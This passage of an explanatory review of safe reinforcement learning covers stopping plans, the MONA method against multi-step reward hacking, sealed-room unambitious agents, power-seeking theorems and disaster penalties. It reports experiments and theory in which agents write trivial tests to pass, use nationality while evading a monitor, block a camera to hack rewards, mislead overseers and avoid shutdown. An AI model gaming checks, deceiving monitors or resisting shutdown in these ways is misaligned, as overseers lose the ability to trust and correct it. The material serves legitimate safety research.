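A plan can be safe for all of its H steps and still end in an irrecoverable state. To prevent this, the designer can require each plan to end in a state where the agent can remain safe indefinitely. For example, a car's plan could end with the car stopped before it reaches an obstacle.

With this requirement, a short horizon limits a car's speed instead of causing a collision. A car that looks 2 seconds ahead would otherwise hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The requirement means it must always be able to stop within 2 seconds, so it can never drive faster than 10 metres per second. A 4-second horizon raises this limit to 20 metres per second.

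Before each action, the car checks that it will still have a complete stopping plan afterwards. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it can follow the old one to a stop. Checking H steps at a time is therefore enough to keep the car safe indefinitely, as long as its model is correct and the obstacle doesn't move.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) applies this idea to more complex machines. The designer first proves that a simple controller can keep the machine safe forever within a small region, such as near a stable hover. A backup policy then learns to bring the machine into that region quickly and safely from elsewhere. While the main policy runs, the system simulates the backup policy for a time T. It changes the main policy's actions when necessary so that the backup can still reach the region safely within T.

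The designer has to verify only the small region and its simple controller, not the learned backup policy. A poor backup policy makes the system more restrictive but not less safe, because a state counts as safe only if the simulated backup succeeds from there. Simulating the backup also avoids calculating safety values on a grid, which would need 10²⁰ points for Yun and colleagues' 10-variable quadrotor at 100 points per variable.

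Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and better performance than all the methods they compared against, both on a quadrotor task that required flying a vertical loop and on a lane-keeping task. A longer horizon T lets the machine operate in more states but adds constraints to calculate before each action. Training a faster backup policy can also expand this set of states, without lengthening the horizon.

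The proof requires a known, deterministic model, a starting state from which the backup policy can reach safety, and frequent enough checks. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, a stopping plan that looks safe may still end in a crash. The designer can allow for this by planning with the weakest plausible brakes, but this lowers the top speed.

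## Short planning horizons against reward hacking

Training with a long horizon helps an agent avoid accidents, but it also rewards early actions that make later cheating possible. Some researchers therefore shorten the horizon during training. If a step's training score doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, the agent has no incentive to set anything up for later.

### Single-step and multi-step hacks

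*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to get the high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake because users rate agreement highly. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

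Suppose a delivery robot earns points whenever a scanner registers a parcel. Honest deliveries bring in 1 point per step on average. The robot could instead spend 10 steps carrying the scanner back to the depot, earning nothing, and then scan the same parcel over and over for 4 points per step. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Horizon | Honest deliveries | Moving the scanner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
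| 10 steps | 10 | 0 | Deliver |
| 13 steps | 13 | 12 | Deliver |
| 14 steps | 14 | 16 | Move the scanner |
| 100 steps | 100 | 360 | Move the scanner |

A horizon of 13 steps or fewer removes the incentive to start the hack. Discounting can also remove it over an infinite horizon, since honest deliveries score higher at any γ below about 0.87, but a hack with a larger reward requires a lower γ. If the moved scanner produced 100 points per step, γ would have to be below 0.63. With a cut-off at 10 steps, later rewards don't count, however large they are.

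Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to detect. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long sequence can take the agent into situations that nobody understands well enough to judge.

### How MONA works

The shortest horizon is one step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. *Open Problems in Myopia* calls agents with this horizon "time-limited myopic". For example, such an agent that learns to imitate a person would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. But a delivery robot with a one-step horizon would never set off, because driving to the customer earns nothing until the parcel arrives.

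Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind, gets the missing foresight from an overseer, which may be a person or another model. The overseer forecasts how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent then picks the action a in state s that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the expected rewards from all later steps. In practice, the agent completes a whole run as usual, and the training program then cuts the run into separate one-step episodes, so that no later reward counts towards an earlier action.

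Picking up the scanner earns the robot no immediate reward, and an overseer would probably see no reason for a delivery robot to do it. The overseer only has to rate driving towards the customer more highly than this, without having to work out that the robot could cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each event to the events it directly influences. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it maximises. For an ordinary agent, such paths lead through every later state to every later reward, so it has an incentive to control all of them. When an agent trained with MONA takes action a_i, it has an incentive to control only the resulting state s_i and that step's two rewards. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval, so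 the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

The agent's performance depends on the approval, r_A. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the expected later return under the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy for the ordinary objective. If r_A equals the expected later return with a human expert in charge, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, because at every step it can pick a better action than the expert would.

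### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first of three experiments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each an input with its correct output. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests should cover. The first copy then wrote a program and received a score equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as this score.

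Ignoring the length penalty, suppose thorough tests get a perfect rating and the program passes 60% of them, for a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Trivial tests might get a rating of 0.8 and let any program pass, for a total of 0.08 + 1 = 1.08. Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because their total is higher. MONA compares only 0.1 with 0.08 at the first step, so it reinforces the thorough tests.

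After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the agent, when asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times and a program that returned its input unchanged. The program passed because the list in the test was already in order. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training earned more reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

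This result depended partly on the rater. David Lindner, who co-developed MONA, suggested on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that the rater had also given higher scores to more thorough tests, despite its instructions. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would not have trained the agent towards either, and the outcome would have depended on what the model already tended to write. Lindner considered the imperfect rater a fair stand-in for a person who senses that ten identical tests are odd without knowing why.

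In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the decision marked as correct, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, but its score dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This showed that the agent was using nationality, although the monitor had found almost nothing. The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

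The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, and a run lasted at most 50 steps. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. This hack returned at least 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, while the intended behaviour returned less than 1.

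The grid was small enough to calculate the best policy for any horizon. Farquhar and colleagues took the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and varied how many steps of reward the agent could plan over. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon gave the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, a one-step agent often failed, but extending its horizon led to less hacking than extending the horizon of an agent with very inaccurate approval.

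In later versions of the grid, blocking the camera took up to three boxes. When the hack required more boxes, the agent needed a longer horizon to find it. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could use this to choose a horizon, but designers usually won't know that length.

MONA reversed hacking that the agent had already learned, as well as keeping new agents from discovering the hack. In one test, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it the intended behaviour about as fast as it taught a new agent. Another experiment, with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents settled on normal bidding under both methods.

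### When approval depends on what actually happens

One way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to show it what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and using the result as approval for the first step. Nationality affected the decisions again, even though the agent still trained on one step at a time. The agent now had an incentive to influence the frozen model instead of an incentive to cooperate with its later self.

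They describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how the action would help if the agent continued | Rejects useful plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
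| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | May predict a high score without revealing that a hack produces it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

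Filan pointed out that more foresight can make an overseer less safe. An overseer won't reward the first step of a hack if it doesn't see where the hack leads, and it will reject the hack if it understands the whole plan. The danger is an overseer that correctly predicts a good-looking result but misses the bad means of reaching it. For example, if an agent proposes setting up a company, the overseer might predict large profits but not that they will come from fraud. Approving the proposal would then reward the first step of the fraud. Lindner agreed that such cases are possible but thought them less likely than the other two cases.

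### The 2026 reproduction

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested replacing the perfect overseer with a learned model. For the original methods, Heath used Google DeepMind's released results, which came from neural-network agents trained for about a million steps. The learned overseer used two small models, one to predict the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict the chance that it would lead to a hack. An action's approval was the first prediction minus the second.

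| Training | Training steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | About 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is weak evidence about learned approval, because the learned-approval agent had only about 1/650 as much training. The absence of hacking is equally weak evidence, because an agent that fails at the task in most runs may not have learned enough to block a camera. Heath warns that longer training could lead either to the intended behaviour or to hacking. None of Heath's tests of learned approval exceeded 3,072 steps, and most used a single training run.

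The learned overseer also gives up part of MONA's main appeal, which is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise hacking. Someone has to label examples of hacking to train the model that predicts it. The perfect approval is similarly limited because it came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Camera Dropbox is good evidence that a short horizon stops an agent from overriding sound advice in pursuit of reward, but it doesn't show how to get sound advice on a task that nobody has solved.

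### An agent confined to one episode

The idea of limiting which outcomes affect an agent's objective is older than MONA. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a theoretical agent that maximises only the reward of its current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. If the operator tries to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps.

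The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door opens. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them. Unlike MONA, this design lets the agent plan over a whole episode, and relies on the walls to contain the effects of its plans until the episode ends.

This reasoning assumes that the agent correctly understands where its rewards come from. Suppose it believes that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, even if someone changes that number later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that eventually alters the memory. This belief and the correct one both fit everything the agent has seen, provided nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a favourable causal diagram doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and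 this applies equally to the diagrams behind MONA.

Their remedy is to penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than the true model, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty increases. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place.

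Nobody could run this agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. The safety proof also applies only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out ambitious behaviour early on. Inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) continued this line of work. MONA applies the same basic idea to language models that developers can train, but without the sealed room or the proof of good behaviour.

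### Discounting and the pull towards power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied the link between foresight and power across many possible goals. They define the power of a state as the average return that an optimal agent can get from there, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best achievable expected return, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

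Suppose an agent can enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or a corridor. From the corridor it moves to one of several rooms and stays there. Every place has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. With three rooms, the power of the shutdown state is 0.5, the average of one random reward, and the power of the corridor is 0.75, the average of the best of three. The share of reward functions for which it is optimal to avoid shutdown depends on γ and on the number of rooms:

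| γ | 3 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the shutdown state and the corridor, so each is better half the time, and the number of rooms is irrelevant. As γ rises, the rooms matter more, and the agent has more reason to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open in environments with certain symmetries. These symmetries are common where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. An agent that maximises its average reward per step also tends to move towards larger sets of possible final states.

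The results describe optimal policies, and designers don't choose rewards at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. A low γ doesn't remove every incentive to gain power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, notes that short-sighted optimal policies might still gather short-term power, rather than the long-term power that far-sighted ones might gather.

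In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), how the overseer grants approval matters as much as the discount factor. If the overseer rates each action by the best outcome it could lead to, a one-step agent will avoid shutdown as often as a long-horizon one. The short horizon removes the incentive to avoid shutdown only if the overseer withholds approval from actions that gain power the task doesn't need.

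### Hacks that survive a short horizon

MONA doesn't address hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could write a program that looked up the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened and that the team discouraged it by penalizing long programs. Dividing the task into smaller steps can make such hacks easier to catch. But a very capable agent might do serious damage in one message or one command, and steps short enough to prevent this may be too short for useful work.

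Longer hacks can also begin by accident. The robot with a 10-step horizon has no incentive to start moving the scanner, but it might carry the scanner three steps towards the depot while doing something else. Finishing the move would then take 7 steps and leave 3 steps of its horizon for scanning, which would earn 12 points, compared with 10 for honest deliveries. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also give an example in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return.

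Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may still produce a model that plans ahead. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an agent writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer may give the first paragraph high approval because the imagined propaganda is persuasive, or because they expect the book to sell. In both cases, training reinforces the plan behind the paragraph.

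Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange and get low approval. This reply is more convincing for agents that learn the task from scratch than for language models, which may be able to plan and persuade before this training begins. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

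Approval might even promote long-term planning. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even when the episodes are short. This warning seems to apply to MONA, because its approval rewards actions for their long-term usefulness. The theorem about control incentives covers only what the training rewards, not the goals a model might learn.

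### What it costs on long tasks

An agent trained with MONA will also miss good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. The standard example is move 37, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have predicted its value.

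Filan thought this example too pessimistic, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves, and Lindner expects this to let MONA perform well beyond human level. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA, at least in a game with a clear score.

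MONA is likely to be harder to apply to 2026 systems that train on long tasks. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps to write a program, and training uses 10,000 runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning can score each run once, by testing the finished program. MONA requires a judgement of every step, or 2 million in all. At a minute each, this would take people more than 33,000 hours, so another model would have to do most of the judging, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's errors. If the judge misjudged 1% of steps independently, 87% of runs would contain at least one mistake, and training wouldn't correct it even if the finished program failed.

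A designer can compromise by letting the agent plan over the rewards of the next M steps and using approval only for what comes after. But the published experiments give little guidance on choosing M for long tasks, since the language-model experiments had two steps and the longer experiments used small grids. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, acknowledges that short-sighted training reduces performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

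In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward, and the possible harm was limited. That advice weakens as agents become more capable. MONA is now easiest to justify for tasks where the final result is hard to check and a disguised failure would be very harmful. When a computer can verify the result completely, as with a formal mathematical proof, a long horizon gives the agent much less opportunity to cheat, so it is harder to justify losing unexpected solutions by using MONA.

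### Safety checks still need foresight

Avoiding irrecoverable states can require looking further ahead than a short training horizon allows. The car that takes 40 steps to stop from 20 metres per second can't learn to brake in time from a one-step reward, because the crash comes many steps after the decision that made it unavoidable. Under MONA, the overseer has to supply this foresight. It could compare the distance to the obstacle with the car's stopping distance and withhold approval from any action that leaves too little room to stop.

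The safety value, the lowest margin that the best policy can maintain, could serve as approval in the same way. A designer can therefore combine a long safety check with a short reward horizon if the check uses a model of the machine that the agent can't influence. The check must also be accurate. If its predictions become part of the training reward, the agent will learn to take unsafe actions that the check passes.

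The conflict remains for dangers that the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose the delivery robot's shortcut earns 6 points more than the long way but damages a bearing that fails 50 steps later. An ordinary agent can learn from the failures if it doesn't discount them too heavily. A one-step agent will keep taking the shortcut however many bearings fail, unless the overseer's approval favours the long way by more than 6 points.

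Someone could inspect the broken robots and correct the overseer's forecasts, but approval would then depend partly on actual outcomes. This seems harmless for a worn bearing, because the robot gains nothing by misleading the inspectors. But if an agent's actions can change what its inspectors see, each correction restores some of the incentive that the short horizon was meant to remove.

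## Keeping expected return and penalising disasters

Every alternative to expected return has a drawback. For example, the worst-case criterion gives too much weight to remote risks, and MONA misses some good plans. A designer can instead keep expected return as the objective and penalise disasters so heavily that the agent avoids them.

### The case for the average

If the penalty for an accident accounts for all its consequences, including injuries, repairs and lost work, then an action with a higher expected return is worth its risk by the designer's own figures. An owner who still dislikes the delivery robot's shortcut, with its 1% risk of losing 500 points, should ask whether 500 points is the right penalty.

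Repetition strengthens this argument. Over many independent trips, the owner receives something close to the average, and the shortcut becomes less and less likely to earn less in total than the long way:

| Trips | Chance that the shortcut earns less |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

Methods for maximising expected return are also the best understood, and they don't need a record of past rewards, as CVaR methods do, or a set of models, as robust methods do.

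### Rare disasters need enormous penalties

To deter the robot from the shortcut, the loss assigned to an accident must exceed 6/p, where p is the chance of an accident. If that chance is one in a million, the loss must exceed 6 million points. If the true loss is 500 points, the robot is right to take the shortcut. A designer who sets the loss above 6 million to prevent this is banning the shortcut regardless of how bad an accident would be.

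A penalty large enough to act as a ban also affects other choices. Suppose the long way carries a one-in-a-million chance that a lorry crushes the robot, with the same loss of 6 million points. The expected return of the long way is then 4 − 6 = −2 points, and the robot does better by staying in the depot.

Large penalties also make learning slow. With a 1% risk and a loss of 500, the robot needs about 2,500 trips to estimate the shortcut's average return with a standard error of 1 point. With a one-in-a-million risk and a loss of 6 million, it needs about 36 million trips.

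The argument from repetition only works if accidents are independent. Suppose 10,000 robots run the same software, and each day there is a 1% chance that a fault in it makes them all crash. If each robot makes one trip a day, the expected daily total is 50,000 points, the same as with independent accidents. But the owner receives 100,000 points on most days and loses 4.9 million on the others.

It also requires the owner to survive long enough to receive the average return. Suppose a company reinvests all its earnings and its fleet grows by half each year, but with a 10% annual chance of an accident that closes the company for good. The expected size of the fleet grows by 35% a year and reaches 3.3 million times its original size after 50 years. The chance that the company still exists by then is 0.5%, but an agent that maximises expected fleet size will keep reinvesting.

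A defender of expected return can fairly reply that fleet size is the wrong reward, because a fleet a million times larger isn't a million times better. But the designer then has to know how much less each extra robot is worth, as well as how heavily to penalise an accident.

### ROSARL's answer to how large a penalty should be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for the smallest penalty that makes the policy with the highest expected return also the safest. They consider undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, such as lava. The safest policy is the one with the lowest chance of ending in an unsafe state. If all other rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

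min {R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

The diameter D is the largest average number of steps to finish under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability C is the smallest difference that changing the policy can make to the chance of finishing safely.

A less safe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D points before reaching its end state, and that state is at least C more likely to be unsafe. A penalty equal to the largest possible gain divided by C therefore cancels that gain.

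For the delivery robot, a trip takes one step, rewards run from 4 to 10, and the routes differ in safety by 0.01. The formula gives (4 − 10) × 1 / 0.01 = −600. The exact threshold is −590, so the formula is only slightly stricter than necessary here. For a one-in-a-million accident, the formula gives −6 million, consistent with the 6/p rule.

The published definition of C compares every pair of different policies, so two equally safe routes make C zero and the penalty infinite. The proof works if C covers only pairs that differ in safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy, which isn't true in general. If the goal is one step away, the lava is two steps away and each step loses the agent a point, the agent goes to the goal even if lava carries no penalty.

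A larger problem is that the safest policy may not be the one a sensible owner wants. Suppose a third route earns nothing, and its chance of disaster is one in a billion lower than that of the long way. C is then one in a billion, and the formula gives a penalty of 10 billion points, which makes the robot give up all its earnings for this tiny improvement. Such a penalty gives safety the same absolute priority that makes the worst-case criterion sacrifice so much return, although the penalty does take probabilities into account.

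### Learning the penalty during training

Calculating C and D exactly requires knowing how every policy behaves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore assume that C is 1, which they consider correct for deterministic tasks with a reachable goal, and estimate the rest from the agent's own values:

1. The agent keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards it has received.
2. It also tracks V_min and V_max, the lowest and highest values among its rewards and its estimates of how good each state is.
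3. When it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with V_min − V_max, or with the lowest reward so far if that is lower.

They expect the penalty to grow after accidents in random environments, as the estimated values fall, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose the designer leaves the whole penalty to the algorithm, so an accident on the shortcut initially earns 0. V_max is 10 and V_min is 0, so the penalty is 10 points. The shortcut still averages 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, which is too high for the accidents to push V_min below 0. The penalty stays at 10 when it should be 590, and the robot keeps taking the shortcut.

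The algorithm did well in tests where danger was more common. The first test used a small grid with a goal, a patch of lava and a 25% chance that a random move would replace the agent's own. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5 points, larger ones slowed learning and smaller ones led to more deaths. The learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety well, and it grew when the researchers made the moves more random.

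The second test was a harder version of PointGoal, in which any collision ended the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues added the learned penalty to TRPO, a standard training algorithm, and compared this with plain TRPO and two methods that had a cost limit of zero. Over ten training runs per method, the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The agent still reached its goals but earned less, because the reward favoured moving directly towards them. Plain TRPO lost only 1 point per collision, so the result shows that a penalty should match the scale of the task's rewards.

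The method covers only unsafe states that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase should be penalised less than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty by severity. Someone would then again have to decide how large each penalty should be.

### When no penalty gives the right amount of risk

If the owner wants no avoidable failures, a large enough penalty can work. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) that a finite penalty is enough in deterministic systems if every irrecoverable state leads to failure within a fixed time. Every larger penalty gives the same optimal behaviour within the safe region. As in Thomas and colleagues' result, the required penalty grows exponentially when failure is slow compared with the agent's horizon. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties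 can hinder exploration and make the values hard to compute accurately, so they recommend the smallest sufficient penalty.

Penalties work less well when the owner accepts some risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a point and then fail. If the permitted risk of failure is 10%, the best policy is to fail 10% of the time. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failing has the same expected return, so training could produce any of them. A separate limit on risk can specify the 10%.

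*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends part of the theory to agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions varied. It proves that for any tolerance δ above zero, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within δ. Such an agent always has some chance of taking a bad action, so the bonus also encourages it to stay in states farther from danger, where more of its possible actions are safe.

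A designer with a shield can penalise unsafe proposals before they cause harm. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports the best results from a penalty proportional to the squared size of the shield's correction, which is smaller for slightly unsafe actions than for very unsafe ones. The penalty gives the agent feedback without an accident, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe once the shield is removed.

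The best weight for such a penalty depends on the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), only higher weights gave stable learning and fewer interventions for a simulated quadrotor, but a low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal.

Methods that adjust the penalty automatically need tuning too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) varied the step size, which sets how quickly a Lagrangian method changes its penalty. At one cost limit, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.15 lowered the average return from 0.607 to 0.

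### Errors in the learned values

All these criteria rely on estimates, so it matters how much an agent loses by acting on wrong estimates. In 1996, Heger extended the analysis of this loss from expected return to the worst-case criterion and showed how expected-return and worst-case problems are related.

The basic bound has the same form for both. If every estimated state value is within ε of the correct one, and the agent picks the action that looks best one step ahead, it loses at most

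2γε / (1 − γ)

The derivation relies only on the update being a contraction, which is true for both the minimum and the average. At γ = 0.99, errors of 1 point can therefore lower the agent's score by up to 198 points under either criterion.

Missing experience can cause a much larger error in the estimate of the worst case than in the estimate of the expected return. If the robot has never had an accident on the shortcut, it values the shortcut at 10. That value is wrong by 5 points as an estimate of the expected return and by 500 as an estimate of the worst case.

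### The criteria compared

In the table, "fixed rule" means a policy that depends only on the current state.

| Criterion | Information needed | Step-by-step update? | Fixed rule enough? | Computation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | A price for every harm | Yes | Yes | Easy for small problems | Accepts disasters that are underpriced |
| Worst case | All possible outcomes, without probabilities | Yes | Yes | Easy for small problems | Lets remote risks decide |
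| Robust expected return | A set of plausible models | Yes, if the set is rectangular | Yes, if rectangular, but it may have to randomise | Can be intractable for other sets | The set is too wide or too narrow |
| CVaR of the return | A risk level and many samples of bad outcomes | Only with extra information in the state | No | A separate solution for each risk level | Too few bad outcomes to learn from |
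| Expected cost budget | A cost for each step and a limit | Yes, once the penalty weight is fixed | Yes, but it may have to randomise | Moderate, with a weight to tune | Clean runs pay for disastrous ones |
| Safety value | A safety margin for every state | Yes, usually with a discount | Yes | Exponential in the number of variables on a grid | A wrong margin or a learning error |
| Return over H steps | A model or samples covering H steps | Yes | No, unless the agent replans | Grows with H, exponentially for exhaustive search | Misses dangers after H steps |
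| One step plus approval | A forecast for every action | Not needed | Yes | Easy for the agent, hard for the overseer | Misses what the overseer misses |

Designers often approximate or combine these criteria. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number of models and requires the policy to meet its cost limit in every one, which avoids an intractable search for the worst plausible model. The safety guarantee holds with high probability if one of the sampled models is close enough to the real world. The proof can require a very large number of samples, but the paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice.

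*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) measures performance with an average but gives safety a separate objective of slowing the long-run rate at which the probability of having stayed safe shrinks. One part of the controller works on performance, and another chooses protective actions assuming that the first will do the worst thing for safety.

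### When a shorter horizon earns more

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a short horizon can raise the expected return when an agent estimates its model of the world from limited data. The agent plans with a discount factor γ, but the researchers score its policy with the true discount factor, γ_eval.

The explanation is overfitting, in which a method treats chance patterns in its data as real. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its predictions of the next state don't matter. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some possible model. With more candidates, a poor policy is more likely to look best because of errors in the data.

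Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning this way is at most

R_max (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it falls as γ rises. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, and it rises with γ and falls with more data.

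The bound shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size. With ten states, two actions, 20 tries of each, rewards of up to 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, planning at γ = 0.9 gives a bound of about 207 on the loss at 95% confidence, even though the loss can never exceed 100.

The experiments are therefore better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent records of 5 to 50 short runs. With γ_eval at 0.99, the best planning discount averaged no more than about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best discount rose as the agent received more data.

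The same pattern appeared in a search algorithm that had an accurate simulator but could try only some possible futures. The algorithm earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

*POMRL* (2022) later supported this result, finding that more data lowers the planning loss and lengthens the best horizon. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for agents that imitate a fixed set of demonstrations. If the model is accurate, planning over a shorter horizon saves computation but can't produce a better policy. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study which features of a problem keep the loss small in that case.

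These findings concern average performance. In the random problems used in the 2015 experiments, mistakes had few lasting consequences because each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. A delivery robot with little data might earn more on ordinary trips at γ = 0.65, but it would ignore the damaged bearing because a loss of 500 points ten steps away would count as only 6.7 points.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and checking the policy against the rest. In their tests this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. But cross-validation can't reveal a danger that is absent from the data.

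### Reward and violations side by side

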